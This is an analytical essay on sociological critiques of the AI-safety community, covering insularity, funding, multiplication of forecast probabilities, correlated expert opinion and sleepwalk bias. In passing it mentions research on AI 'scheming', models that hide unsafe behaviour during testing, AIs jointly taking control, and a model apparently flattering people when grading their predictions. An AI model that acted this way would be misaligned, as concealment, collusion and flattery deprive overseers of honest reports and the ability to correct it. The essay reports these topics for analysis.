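# Sociological critiques of the AI-safety community: insularity, political constraints and human adaptation

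## The AI-safety community and the argument its critics dispute

The AI-safety community is a network of researchers, funders, forums and campaigners who work on catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it grew out of two older movements. Rationalists, who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to improve their own reasoning, began to worry about AI long before most computer scientists did. Effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to do good, became a main source of the field's money and staff. Critics argue on sociological grounds that the community is small and talks mostly to itself, that it moves too quickly from what AI models can do to superintelligence and control of the physical world, and that its forecasts leave out institutions, politics and people's capacity to adapt.

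Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with their decision to join the field. A few established academics developed the ideas further. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a paperclip-maximising AI in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for "human-compatible" AI at Berkeley in 2016. Most academics stayed away, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they dismissed the subject as "very fringe". This history complicates the charge of insularity a little, since the community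 built its own institutions partly because universities showed little interest.

Those institutions now include research non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, the model-testing organisation METR, and MATS, a training programme whose applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years. How many people the field employs depends on how AI safety is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the simplest definition, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They also show that people in the field often reserve the label for catastrophic risk from future systems. Using roughly this narrower definition, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, itself a product of effective altruism, estimates in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* that only a few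 thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. The number inside the AI companies looks smaller still. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people who work on safety there might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Funding has grown much faster than headcount. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). One grant, for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, was $160 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders, with figures that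 are often best guesses and sometimes overlap. By these figures, Coefficient accounts for about 70% of the group's giving in 2025 and a little over half of what the group expects to give in 2026. Its share falls mainly because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, plan to give far more. The field is therefore becoming less dependent on one couple's fortune, though part of the new money comes from OpenAI shares.

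People move between these bodies, the companies and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (from which METR grew), and then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Transformer, which has reported on the field's insularity, is also linked to the field, since its main funder is Coefficient.

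### The argument in five steps

Members of the community argue in many ways that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Most of the criticism considered here responds to roughly the following version of the argument.

1. AI models keep getting better at research tasks such as writing code, running experiments and solving mathematical problems.
2. They become good enough to do most or all AI research themselves.
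3. Superintelligence follows, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.
4. Superintelligent AI gains power in the physical world, for instance over factories, laboratories, weapons or governments.
5. People and institutions fail to stop it in time.

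Many forecasters use the term "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a milestone between automated research and superintelligence, when AI can do virtually everything top humans can do at a computer, at least as well, faster and more cheaply. The fourth step in the list also has an unstated premise, because the outcome would be a catastrophe only if the AI pursued aims that conflict with human interests or served people who do.

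Few informed critics still dispute that models improve at research tasks. 80,000 Hours points to GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions on which the best models barely beat guesswork in mid-2023 and on which many models have outscored human experts since early 2025. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the sceptical essay *AI as Normal Technology*, instead question what such scores measure. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk with their opponents, the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They deny that this would make the underlying jobs easy to automate, because a model could fix a test's software bugs at a superhuman rate and still be unable to replace a software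 engineer.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct most of their criticism at the step from automated research to superintelligence. They stress diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by people and organisations, as distinct from its invention. They think nobody will build strong AGI inside a laboratory, because it needs a feedback loop with the real world, and that loop limits the pace. The *AI 2027* forecasters reply, in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that a self-improvement loop will start within two to ten years and produce models so capable that such limits will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

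Other critics would grant superintelligence for the sake of argument but question how it could gain control of anything in the physical world. Factories take time to build, experiments take time to run, and a machine that can only produce text needs people to do physical work for it. Some people in the AI-safety community share part of this doubt. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covered 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit in February 2026. One respondent expected robots to be the limiting factor in automating more than 90% of jobs, and would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

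The most sociologically minded critics dispute the last step. They argue that forecasters underrate political constraints, the limits that laws, interests, public opinion, bureaucracies and rivalry between states place on what any actor can do. They say forecasters also underrate adaptation, the changes that people and institutions make in response to a new technology or danger, including defences against it. Political constraints can also slow the earlier steps, for example if a government refuses permission for a data centre.

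These critics hold a range of positions. Some dismiss the possibility of AI catastrophe altogether, as most academics apparently once did. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take catastrophic harms seriously and want researchers on bias and surveillance to have an equal place in the field. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change, yet they signed the joint statement declaring that alignment remains unsolved and that current AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems. Krueger, who says the community's habits put off established academics, is himself an AI-safety researcher.

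### What multiplying the steps can and cannot do

A common objection to the argument is arithmetical. If every step must hold, the probability of the conclusion is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Five steps at 0.8 each give about 0.33, and five at 0.6 each give about 0.08. Someone who finds every step more likely than not can therefore still think the conclusion quite unlikely.

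People who take the risk seriously reason this way too. According to the summary *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, multiplied the probabilities of several enabling steps in 2021 and estimated a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used different steps in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He put the chance that someone eventually builds superintelligent agents at 0.9, that ordinary training fails to align them at 0.3, that better methods then fail as well at 0.3, that no near miss leads people to shut the systems down at 0.4, and that the AI can disempower everyone at 0.8. The product is 2.6%. His optimism comes mostly from alignment research and human reaction to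 warnings, and hardly at all from doubts about whether AI will become powerful. He also called it insane to accept a risk of that size.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered him with an objection based on what Yudkowsky had named the "multiple stage fallacy" a decade earlier. According to this objection, people who break an event into stages don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to give middling probabilities to anything uncertain, so a long enough list of stages can make almost any event look improbable.

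Failing to update can change the estimate a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, AI overcomes obstacles easily, and each of the five steps has a probability of 0.95. In the other it does not, and each step has a probability of 0.25. A forecaster who considers any step on its own will correctly give it a probability of 0.6. Multiplying 0.6 by itself for all five steps gives about 0.08, but the chance that all five happen is the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.25⁵, which is about 0.39, nearly five times as high. The multiplication rule is valid, but the forecaster has used the wrong probabilities for the later steps. Once the first step has happened, the first kind of world is more likely, so the probability of the second step should rise to about 0.8.

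Correlation of this kind is plausible for parts of the real argument. If AI systems can automate research, that is some evidence that they can also solve physical engineering problems. Correlation seems much less plausible for the political step. A visibly fast and alarming rise in capabilities might make governments more likely to act. In that case, the probability of failing to stop it would fall as the earlier steps came true, and simply multiplying the probabilities would overstate the risk. The dispute therefore depends partly on how people respond to danger they can see, which cannot be settled by calculation.

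Some risks from AI don't depend on automated research leading to superintelligence. 80,000 Hours notes that malicious people could use AI to design bioweapons even if it never automates much human labour. Bentham's Bulldog puts misuse at 8%, three times his figure for misalignment. Harms adds that people might gradually lose control through competition with AI systems that none of them chose to put in charge. These routes raise the total risk from AI, but they don't support the argument that runs from automated research to superintelligence. A critic who has shown that argument to be weak has therefore still made a useful point, even if the overall danger remains high.

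Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge. He said that he had explicitly conditioned each number on the earlier ones, and that people also err in the opposite direction when they forget to multiply at all. Harms himself shows how easily dividing an argument into stages can create alarm. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the cumulative chance of doom is 63%. A list of steps seems most useful for finding where two people disagree, and the probability obtained by multiplying the steps deserves less trust than any of the individual estimates.

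### Three claims that need separate evidence

Disputes about the community often run together three claims:

- The community is insular.
- Its forecasts omit political constraints and adaptation.
- Its forecasts are therefore wrong.

Evidence about insularity comes from who funds, hires, reads and reviews whom. Researchers at Princeton, for example, have studied the field's epistemic culture, meaning the shared practices, institutions and norms by which a group produces claims and accepts them as knowledge. Reading a forecast is enough to tell whether it omits politics, but judging whether it is wrong requires seeing what happens, or at least having a better model of events.

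The inferences between the claims are weaker than they look. An insular group could still hire good political scientists, and a forecast that leaves out politics could err in either direction, since politics may speed AI up. One respondent to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* clearly had politics in mind and drew an alarming conclusion: "Competition between companies and countries means we build superintelligence." Respondents most wanted to expand advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States, while technical safety research ranked tenth of fourteen areas. That makes it hard to say that the community's leaders ignore politics in 2026. But wanting to influence governments is different from predicting how they will behave, and critics can fairly question the community's predictions.

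Concluding that the community is wrong because it is insular commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its origin without testing it. Yudkowsky's fan fiction, for example, has no bearing on whether AI systems can improve AI systems. Harms similarly objects to reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* who dwell on how confident Yudkowsky and Soares are. He regards this as an ad hominem that does not address the book's thesis.

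But most people cannot test the claim themselves, so they treat the fact that many well-informed people seem worried as evidence. The less independently those people reached their views, the weaker that evidence is. The median estimate among the 59 summit attendees was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Commenters objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, circulated memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled the attendees. The organisers agreed that this had an effect but thought it smaller than the critics supposed, since many attendees would have thought about these questions before the survey, and many probably answered it before reading the memos.

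Under a standard statistical formula, n answers whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The 59 answers are therefore equivalent to about nine independent answers if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but shared reading, employers and funders all increase it.

Selection works differently because it biases the group's estimates in one direction. People who find the argument unconvincing rarely build a career on it or attend a summit about existential security, so the group's average estimate will tend to be higher than that of everyone who has considered the question, as the survey's organisers acknowledge. The middle half of attendees' dates for a 50% chance of AGI ran from 2031 to 2036. One commenter compared this with a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers,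 in which the middle half of answers for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The surveys were conducted more than two years apart and asked about different milestones, so selection can explain only part of the gap. A reader who discounts the summit's agreement almost entirely is left with no estimate rather than a low one, and still has to judge the five steps on their merits.

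## Whether the field is insular

Shazeda Ahmed and four other Princeton researchers studied the community's epistemic culture in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Ahmed had earlier presented the work in progress at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), alongside a second project on how alignment researchers work. Much of her previous research was on technology and the state in China, and she had also worked at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

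### How the community sustains itself

Sociologists of science first used the idea of an epistemic culture to compare how physicists and molecular biologists arrive at accepted results. Ahmed and her colleagues apply it to AI safety and ask what social, intellectual and organisational practices sustain the community. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

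They illustrate the process with an imagined computer science student. She joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds web forums on the future of AI, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped her main decisions is also influencing how companies, universities and governments think about AI. She has met the problem, the arguments for taking it seriously, her job and her colleagues through one network, though nobody has deceived her and each step seems reasonable.

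Money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried sped this up. In 2022 he committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed and her colleagues say many of its grants strengthened these communities and their influence on outsiders. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

The study looks at four mechanisms: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Its authors argue that these reinforce one another and fuse the community's moral convictions with its claims to knowledge. Other sources allow at least a rough check on each mechanism.

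The field brings people in through career advice and forums, and some members dislike how this works. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, an essay from inside the field, describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" in which a newcomer hopes to double his impact by recruiting two people like himself, though nobody would do the research if everybody did this. Transformer reports that anyone who wants to join the AI Alignment Forum, the field's inner forum, must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and that the moderators don't regard a professional job in alignment as sufficient. Academic journals also have gatekeepers, but a stranger can submit a paper without first becoming known to the editors.

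People in the AI-safety community use forecast dates and probabilities to choose careers and direct grants. Short forecasts can also reduce the scrutiny they receive. Someone who expects AGI within two years has little reason to spend a year getting a paper through peer review, and so avoids reviewers who might have questioned the forecast.

Prize competitions can reinforce a shared view or test it, depending on what they reward. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy launched a contest for new considerations that might change its views on AI timelines and catastrophic risk, and received 135 submissions. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 to write up a forecasting tournament on existential risk, because it wanted challenges to its worldview. It had not funded the tournament itself. This is unusual for a funder, but Open Philanthropy ran the contest on its own views and so had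 a good deal of say over which objections counted. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting made more use of outside judges. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes its competition for advice that an official could read in 15 minutes, with judges from energy, national security, the military and international affairs as well as AI policy. The organisers complained that most AI policy work amounts to a literature review of technical risks.

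A study of this kind can show how ideas spread through a community and why so many of its members share them. It cannot show that the AI-safety community is more closed than others, because Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately exclude parallel communities, including the AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present harms. Economists and climate scientists also have forums, forecasts, prizes and senior people who advise students. The study also cannot show that the community's claims are false, since judging claims by their origins would be a genetic fallacy, although Ahmed and her colleagues call an understanding of the culture "crucial to evaluating these claims".

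How insular the community looks also depends on where one draws its border. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) credits AI researchers as a whole with the 2015 Puerto Rico conference on beneficial AI and with the Asilomar principles of 2017, which several thousand of them signed. It lists both Russell's safety centre at Berkeley and the AI Now Institute as products of the same movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might dominate people. The central worry is therefore decades older than LessWrong, even if LessWrong did much to spread it.

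A LessWrong user posted the study's abstract and introduction, which drew only three comments, none of them about the argument. One reader found the text hard to follow and could not identify its main point, the poster explained that the paper was not theirs, and the last comment was about formatting. This is weak evidence of insularity, because the post left out the detailed analysis and most posts on any forum attract little notice. Outsiders have made more use of the paper. Tech Policy Press draws on it in arguing about what AI safety should mean, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite it in their philosophical work on the same question.

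### What researchers gained and lost by leaving universities

Of the mechanisms that may make the field insular, research papers have the most testimony behind them. Much of it comes from interviews that the journalist Celia Ford conducted with researchers for *Transformer* about the decision to do safety research in companies and non-profits and to publish much of it without academic peer review.

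The main benefit was speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told her that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the Alignment Research Center, explained why people with short timelines don't want to spend time writing. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that academic computer science is not structured to support the cost of training frontier models. A small network also saves effort. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said that he had to vet strangers but could simply message people he knew. This is sensible for any one hire, but when everyone in a field reasons this way, newcomers without connections have a much harder time.

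Giving up peer review in computer science was also not a great loss. It is unpaid and slow, and so many reviewers have used ChatGPT to do it that ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, publicly condemned the practice. Researchers throughout machine learning now post papers online before review. Gleave observed that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of a conference. Safety researchers who skip journals are partly following the habits of machine-learning researchers in general.

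The losses are harder to measure. David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, which is close to a definition of insularity. They also said that they did not know how to write such papers, that they were too busy, and that nobody wanted to write them. Specialists in natural language processing similarly complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do, ignore the established literature and rediscover its methods. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

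An insular field also loses protection against wishful or fearful readings of its results. Ford cites a paper on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals by AI systems, which compares current work with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. Its authors worry that concerned researchers may over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour, especially because a small, overlapping group writes most of the papers. They take the risk seriously and want stricter methods for studying it. In a related criticism, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributes it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

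Researchers inside AI companies face a different filter. A former OpenAI employee described to Ford an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers before release, and said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If that is typical, company review makes published work more reassuring, the opposite of the bias that critics usually attribute to the safety community.

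Readers of Transformer disagreed about the critique. One said that most scholars on the MATS training programme do publish at a main conference, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had drawn in traditional academics with a £15 million grant round in which it could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Another called the critique "a few years out of date", because recruitment no longer centres on rationalists and effective altruists, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. A third, who runs an AI safety programme, sided with Ford, saying that the community has a start-up mindset and spends too little time checking its assumptions. These are unverified comments by people with a stake in the matter. Whether academia would do better is still a good question, but it can't be settled through interviews.

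### What the counts show

The largest relevant dataset comes from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, presented at a 2026 conference. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing venues between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each paper by its share of safety and ethics keywords and each author by their papers, then looked at who wrote with whom. To keep the network from being too sparse, they left out authors with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors.

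They found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one of the two groups. Of the collaborations that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the groups counts against each group separately but only once in the total. The three percentages are consistent with about 77 collaborations within ethics and 36 between the groups for every 100 within safety. If groups of those sizes mixed at random, about 51% of collaborations would stay within a group, so the separation is real and fairly large.

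Two other results seem weaker on closer inspection. Roytburg and Miller stress that contact between the fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of that concentration arises because a few people across the whole network write with very many others, and it has little to do with the divide. By their own classification, 51% of the authors in the network had used both safety and ethics keywords. The percentages above fit a simple division into two groups, so the calculation presumably either leaves these mixed authors out or assigns each to one side. Counting them as a separate category would give a rather different picture from one of two sealed camps.

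The study also measures a narrower kind of insularity than the one in dispute. It tests whether safety researchers write papers with ethics researchers, and finds the ethics side only slightly more open. It does not test whether safety researchers are cut off from the rest of computer science or from political science. Roytburg and Miller count safety papers by people who may never have looked at LessWrong, but leave out preprints and forum posts, where the most inward-looking work would be. Their count of 2,874 pure safety papers at these conferences does show that a large amount of safety research, broadly defined, goes through ordinary academic channels, which supports the readers who thought Ford's picture incomplete.

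In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) tested whether anyone independent checks the results, which is closer to Ford's concern. He coded ten alignment papers for five practices. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations in substance, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the last proportion runs from 0% to 27.8%. Navaie was the only coder and presents the exercise as a pilot for a larger study.

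The count of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because a paper reporting a new result can seldom cite a replication that nobody has had time to attempt. Navaie also has no comparison sample from other fields, and he acknowledges that independent verification is limited in mainstream AI too. His better argument is that alignment research needs stricter checks than ordinary AI research because it tries to show that something terrible will not happen.

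*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views clustered around two pictures, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet many did not know specific AI safety concepts, and the least concerned were the least familiar with them. Field concludes that the community should explain its basic concepts better, which would help if unfamiliarity explains the lack of concern. But people who already find the risk plausible may go on to learn the vocabulary, or knowing the vocabulary may mostly reflect belonging to certain social circles. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Under all three, the arguments are not well known beyond the people who accept them, and many unconcerned experts did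 not reach their view by studying the arguments and rejecting them.

### A critic inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment in October 2024, knew the arguments well and had been posting links to AI safety papers and resources for years. In a thread he meant as constructive criticism, he had told effective altruists that they were not thinking clearly about AI risk and should not seek power, because their movement was too dysfunctional to use it well. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied at length that October.

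The exchange began with two errors Mowshowitz had made a week earlier. He had described Achiam as OpenAI's head of alignment, a job Achiam did not hold, and had interpreted some of Achiam's old comments as a denial that misaligned AI was a real risk. Mowshowitz apologised for both errors, went through Achiam's public statements, and showed him a draft. He concluded that Achiam did think the risk was real, had worked on reducing it, and had often corrected sceptics who dismissed it outright. Achiam did reject a particular family of scenarios associated with Yudkowsky, along with their timelines and probabilities.

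According to Mowshowitz, Achiam treated even a 5% estimate of such an outcome as a sign of muddled thinking and considered the community's shorter timelines wildly unrealistic. Mowshowitz replied that many people at OpenAI, including its chief executive Sam Altman, had by then voiced similar timelines. If the people building the systems share these timelines, the view is not unique to effective altruists, although the two groups overlap and the companies have commercial reasons to sound confident.

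Achiam estimated the chance of misaligned AGI killing every human by 2032 at about one in a million. This estimate does not cover an irreversible loss of control that leaves people alive, a takeover that kills billions but leaves survivors, or anything that happens after 2032. Mowshowitz pointed this out and found the figure less crazy as a result, though still alarmingly low. He also noted that his own estimate was compatible with Achiam's longer-range view that the chance of doom within a hundred years was much less than 100%.

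One commenter asked Achiam, in effect, which part of the estimate made it so small. The estimate is the product of three probabilities: that AGI arrives by 2032, that it then violently takes over, and that the takeover kills literally everyone before the deadline. If the first and last are each 0.1, the chance of a takeover given AGI must be one in 10,000 for the product to be one in a million. If the first is instead 0.5, that chance must be one in 50,000. The commenter thought a successful takeover probably would not kill everyone, so the estimate may be small partly because of how the event is worded. But it seems hard to reach one in a million without great confidence that AGI will not arrive in time or that it will not take over.

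Mowshowitz objected that nobody can be that sure of his own model of the world. For example, if Achiam allowed a 1% chance that his general picture was wrong, and the risk in that case were 1%, this alone would contribute one in 10,000, a hundred times his total estimate. People are still right to give tiny probabilities to many precisely described disasters, and the death of all eight billion people within about eight years is an extreme one. The calculation shows only that anyone defending such a low number has to address the chance that their general picture is wrong.

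Achiam and Mowshowitz disagreed more usefully about ordinary safety practice. In 2021 Achiam had argued that AI developers could achieve the safety they needed by adapting the best practices of other industries. Mowshowitz agreed that such practices were necessary, and noted that some major companies fell well short of them and that any law requiring them faced fierce opposition. But he did not think they would be sufficient, because the threats were so different. Navaie also wants AI safety to learn from aviation, medicine and nuclear power, and mentions the aviation target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. But he says that alignment has no comparable accident statistics, no stable conditions for collecting them and no well-defined list of failure modes. Advanced models may also hide unsafe behaviour during testing, a problem that aircraft and reactor engineers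 largely don't face. Achiam's approach looks promising if developers can detect and survive the early failures, but experience from other industries would offer much less protection if a system can conceal its faults until it is too powerful to correct.

Mowshowitz and Achiam disagreed less than their rhetoric suggests about whether people would hand power to AI. Mowshowitz recalled that people used to say nobody would connect an AI to the internet or give an AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet, and that people then did both. He thought that individuals, companies and countries that refuse to delegate to a more effective AI fall behind those that do. Achiam also expected AIs to receive power, and wanted to plan for it by giving separate systems well-defined tasks under written specifications. Mowshowitz doubted that this would last, because customers want general agents that can handle vague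 instructions. Achiam expected AIs acting for different people to cooperate readily. Mowshowitz asked why they would, and how full cooperation among them would differ from their taking control together. Some of Mowshowitz's readers thought he was too pessimistic here. One expected alignment to come in degrees, so that a partial success could still produce a tolerable world.

Mowshowitz also tried to defend Yudkowsky's record, which Achiam had disparaged, by asking two AI models to grade his predictions. He found the results respectable. A reader then asked Claude to grade the predictions of Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, and it rated them "mostly true" as well. The reader suspected that Claude tends to speak well of people. Since the test gave good marks to people in opposite camps, it is weak evidence for the accuracy of either.

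The exchange offers evidence both for and against insularity. Achiam was a senior insider who thought effective altruists had talked themselves into extreme views. Mowshowitz, a prominent rationalist, first misread him and then worked hard to correct the misreading. Readers who replied argued with both of them. But almost everyone involved shared a vocabulary and followed the same few people online, which limits what an outsider can learn from any agreement among them.

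### How much a shared opinion is worth

The formula that shrank the 59 summit attendees to about nine or two independent answers puts a number on that limit. To see where it comes from, suppose n experts each estimate some quantity, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a variance of σ²/n, so a larger group gives a more reliable average. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average becomes

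σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Setting this equal to σ²/m, the variance for m independent experts, gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For 100 experts, m is about 9 when ρ is 0.1 and about 2 when ρ is 0.5.

As the group grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand experts provide as much evidence as 9.9 independent ones, hardly more than the first hundred did. A movement that recruits people who have read the same books therefore gains workers but very little evidence. An outsider adds far more evidence. If one independent and equally competent person joins 100 experts whose errors correlate at 0.5, and the two sources are properly weighted, the equivalent number of independent experts rises from about 2 to about 3.

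Agreement among experts doesn't show that their errors are correlated. A hundred engineers who have each inspected a bridge may all say it is safe because it is. Nobody has measured the correlation of errors for AI risk. Estimating it requires many questions with known answers, which the question of human extinction can't provide. Interviewers can try to lower the correlation. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), for instance, asked people in the field to answer from their own picture of the world and to avoid deferring to others. That may reduce deliberate deference, but it can't remove the effect of having learned that picture from the same sources.

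The formula also leaves out any bias that everyone shares, such as the one that selection produces among people who work on AI risk. Outsiders can share a bias too. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) did not expect certain AI capabilities relevant to biological weapons before 2030, although some of those capabilities had apparently already arrived. These forecasters differed in training and habits from the typical LessWrong reader, but they still erred in the same direction.

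Agreement among the community's critics therefore needs the same discount. Critics also read one another, cite the same few studies and meet at the same conferences, and the figures for ethics researchers suggest that they co-author within their own group almost as often as safety researchers do. The number of people on each side is almost no evidence of which side is right. If errors correlate at 0.5 within each group, 20 critics provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones, and 100 community members provide about as much as 2.0.

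## Whether forecasters underestimate how people react to danger

Forecasters can share a mistake that can't be detected by counting how many of them agree. Critics of the AI-safety community often suspect it of one such mistake, assuming that other people won't react as a danger grows. The philosopher Stefan Schubert named this "sleepwalk bias" in a short 2016 LessWrong post, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*.

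### Warnings and predictions

Sleepwalk bias is the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Schubert's examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a bloody revolution, later predictions of environmental collapse and exhausted resources, and the year-2000 bug, a fault in how older software stored dates. He thinks most of these could have ended in catastrophe if people hadn't worked hard to prevent it.

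He suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The second is that people don't keep predictions (what they would bet on) separate from warnings (what they think will happen unless somebody acts). Warnings have limited force because everyone knows that somebody will act. Anyone who wants action then has a reason to predict disaster outright, and if the prediction gets people to act as intended, it turns out false.

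Schubert concluded that if people who study existential risk share the bias, that is one reason to worry somewhat less, though other considerations could outweigh it. He allowed that they might have thought about the problem enough to overcome the bias or even overcorrect for it. He also thought relaxing would be dangerous, since an optimistic prediction can defeat itself too.

His readers answered with examples of disasters that people had failed to prevent. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War, and the crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Schubert replied that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disasters, but that forecasters expect it more often than it happens. A disaster counts against his claim only if people had wrongly expected somebody to prevent it. At least one example, the 2008 financial crisis, seems to meet this condition,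 because the reader who raised it said that private traders had trusted the monetary authorities to keep the system safe.

Another reader pointed out that anyone can pick examples, and that a proper test would need a representative sample of predictions and warnings, which nobody in the discussion had. Even a good sample would be hard to interpret, because an averted disaster and a false alarm look much the same afterwards. For example, programmers repaired a great deal of software before 2000 and little went wrong, but that could be because the repairs worked or because the danger was small to begin with.

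Because of these counterexamples, Schubert added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. People may fail to respond in time if a catastrophe arrives too fast, is hard to observe, or matters less to voters than their immediate concerns. They may also see it clearly and still fail because they are in conflict, each hopes that others will bear the burden, or the problem is technically harder than they thought. AI could plausibly meet all of these conditions. Schubert suggested that AGI might be hard to observe, although this has become less true since AI agents broke into real organisations' systems in 2026. He concluded that forecasters should model the likely response to each risk separately rather than rely on the average response to past scares.

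### How much the response changes a forecast

One way to do this is to make conditional forecasts, which *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends. A forecaster gives one probability of disaster if people act and another if they don't, and then says how likely they are to act. Suppose that disaster is 50% likely without action and 5% likely with it, and that action is 80% likely. The overall forecast is

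0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14.

Somebody who says 50% as a warning and somebody who says 14% as a prediction may therefore agree completely about the technology. The essay suggests that some of the wide disagreement about AI risk may arise because people assume different amounts of regulation and investment in safety without saying so.

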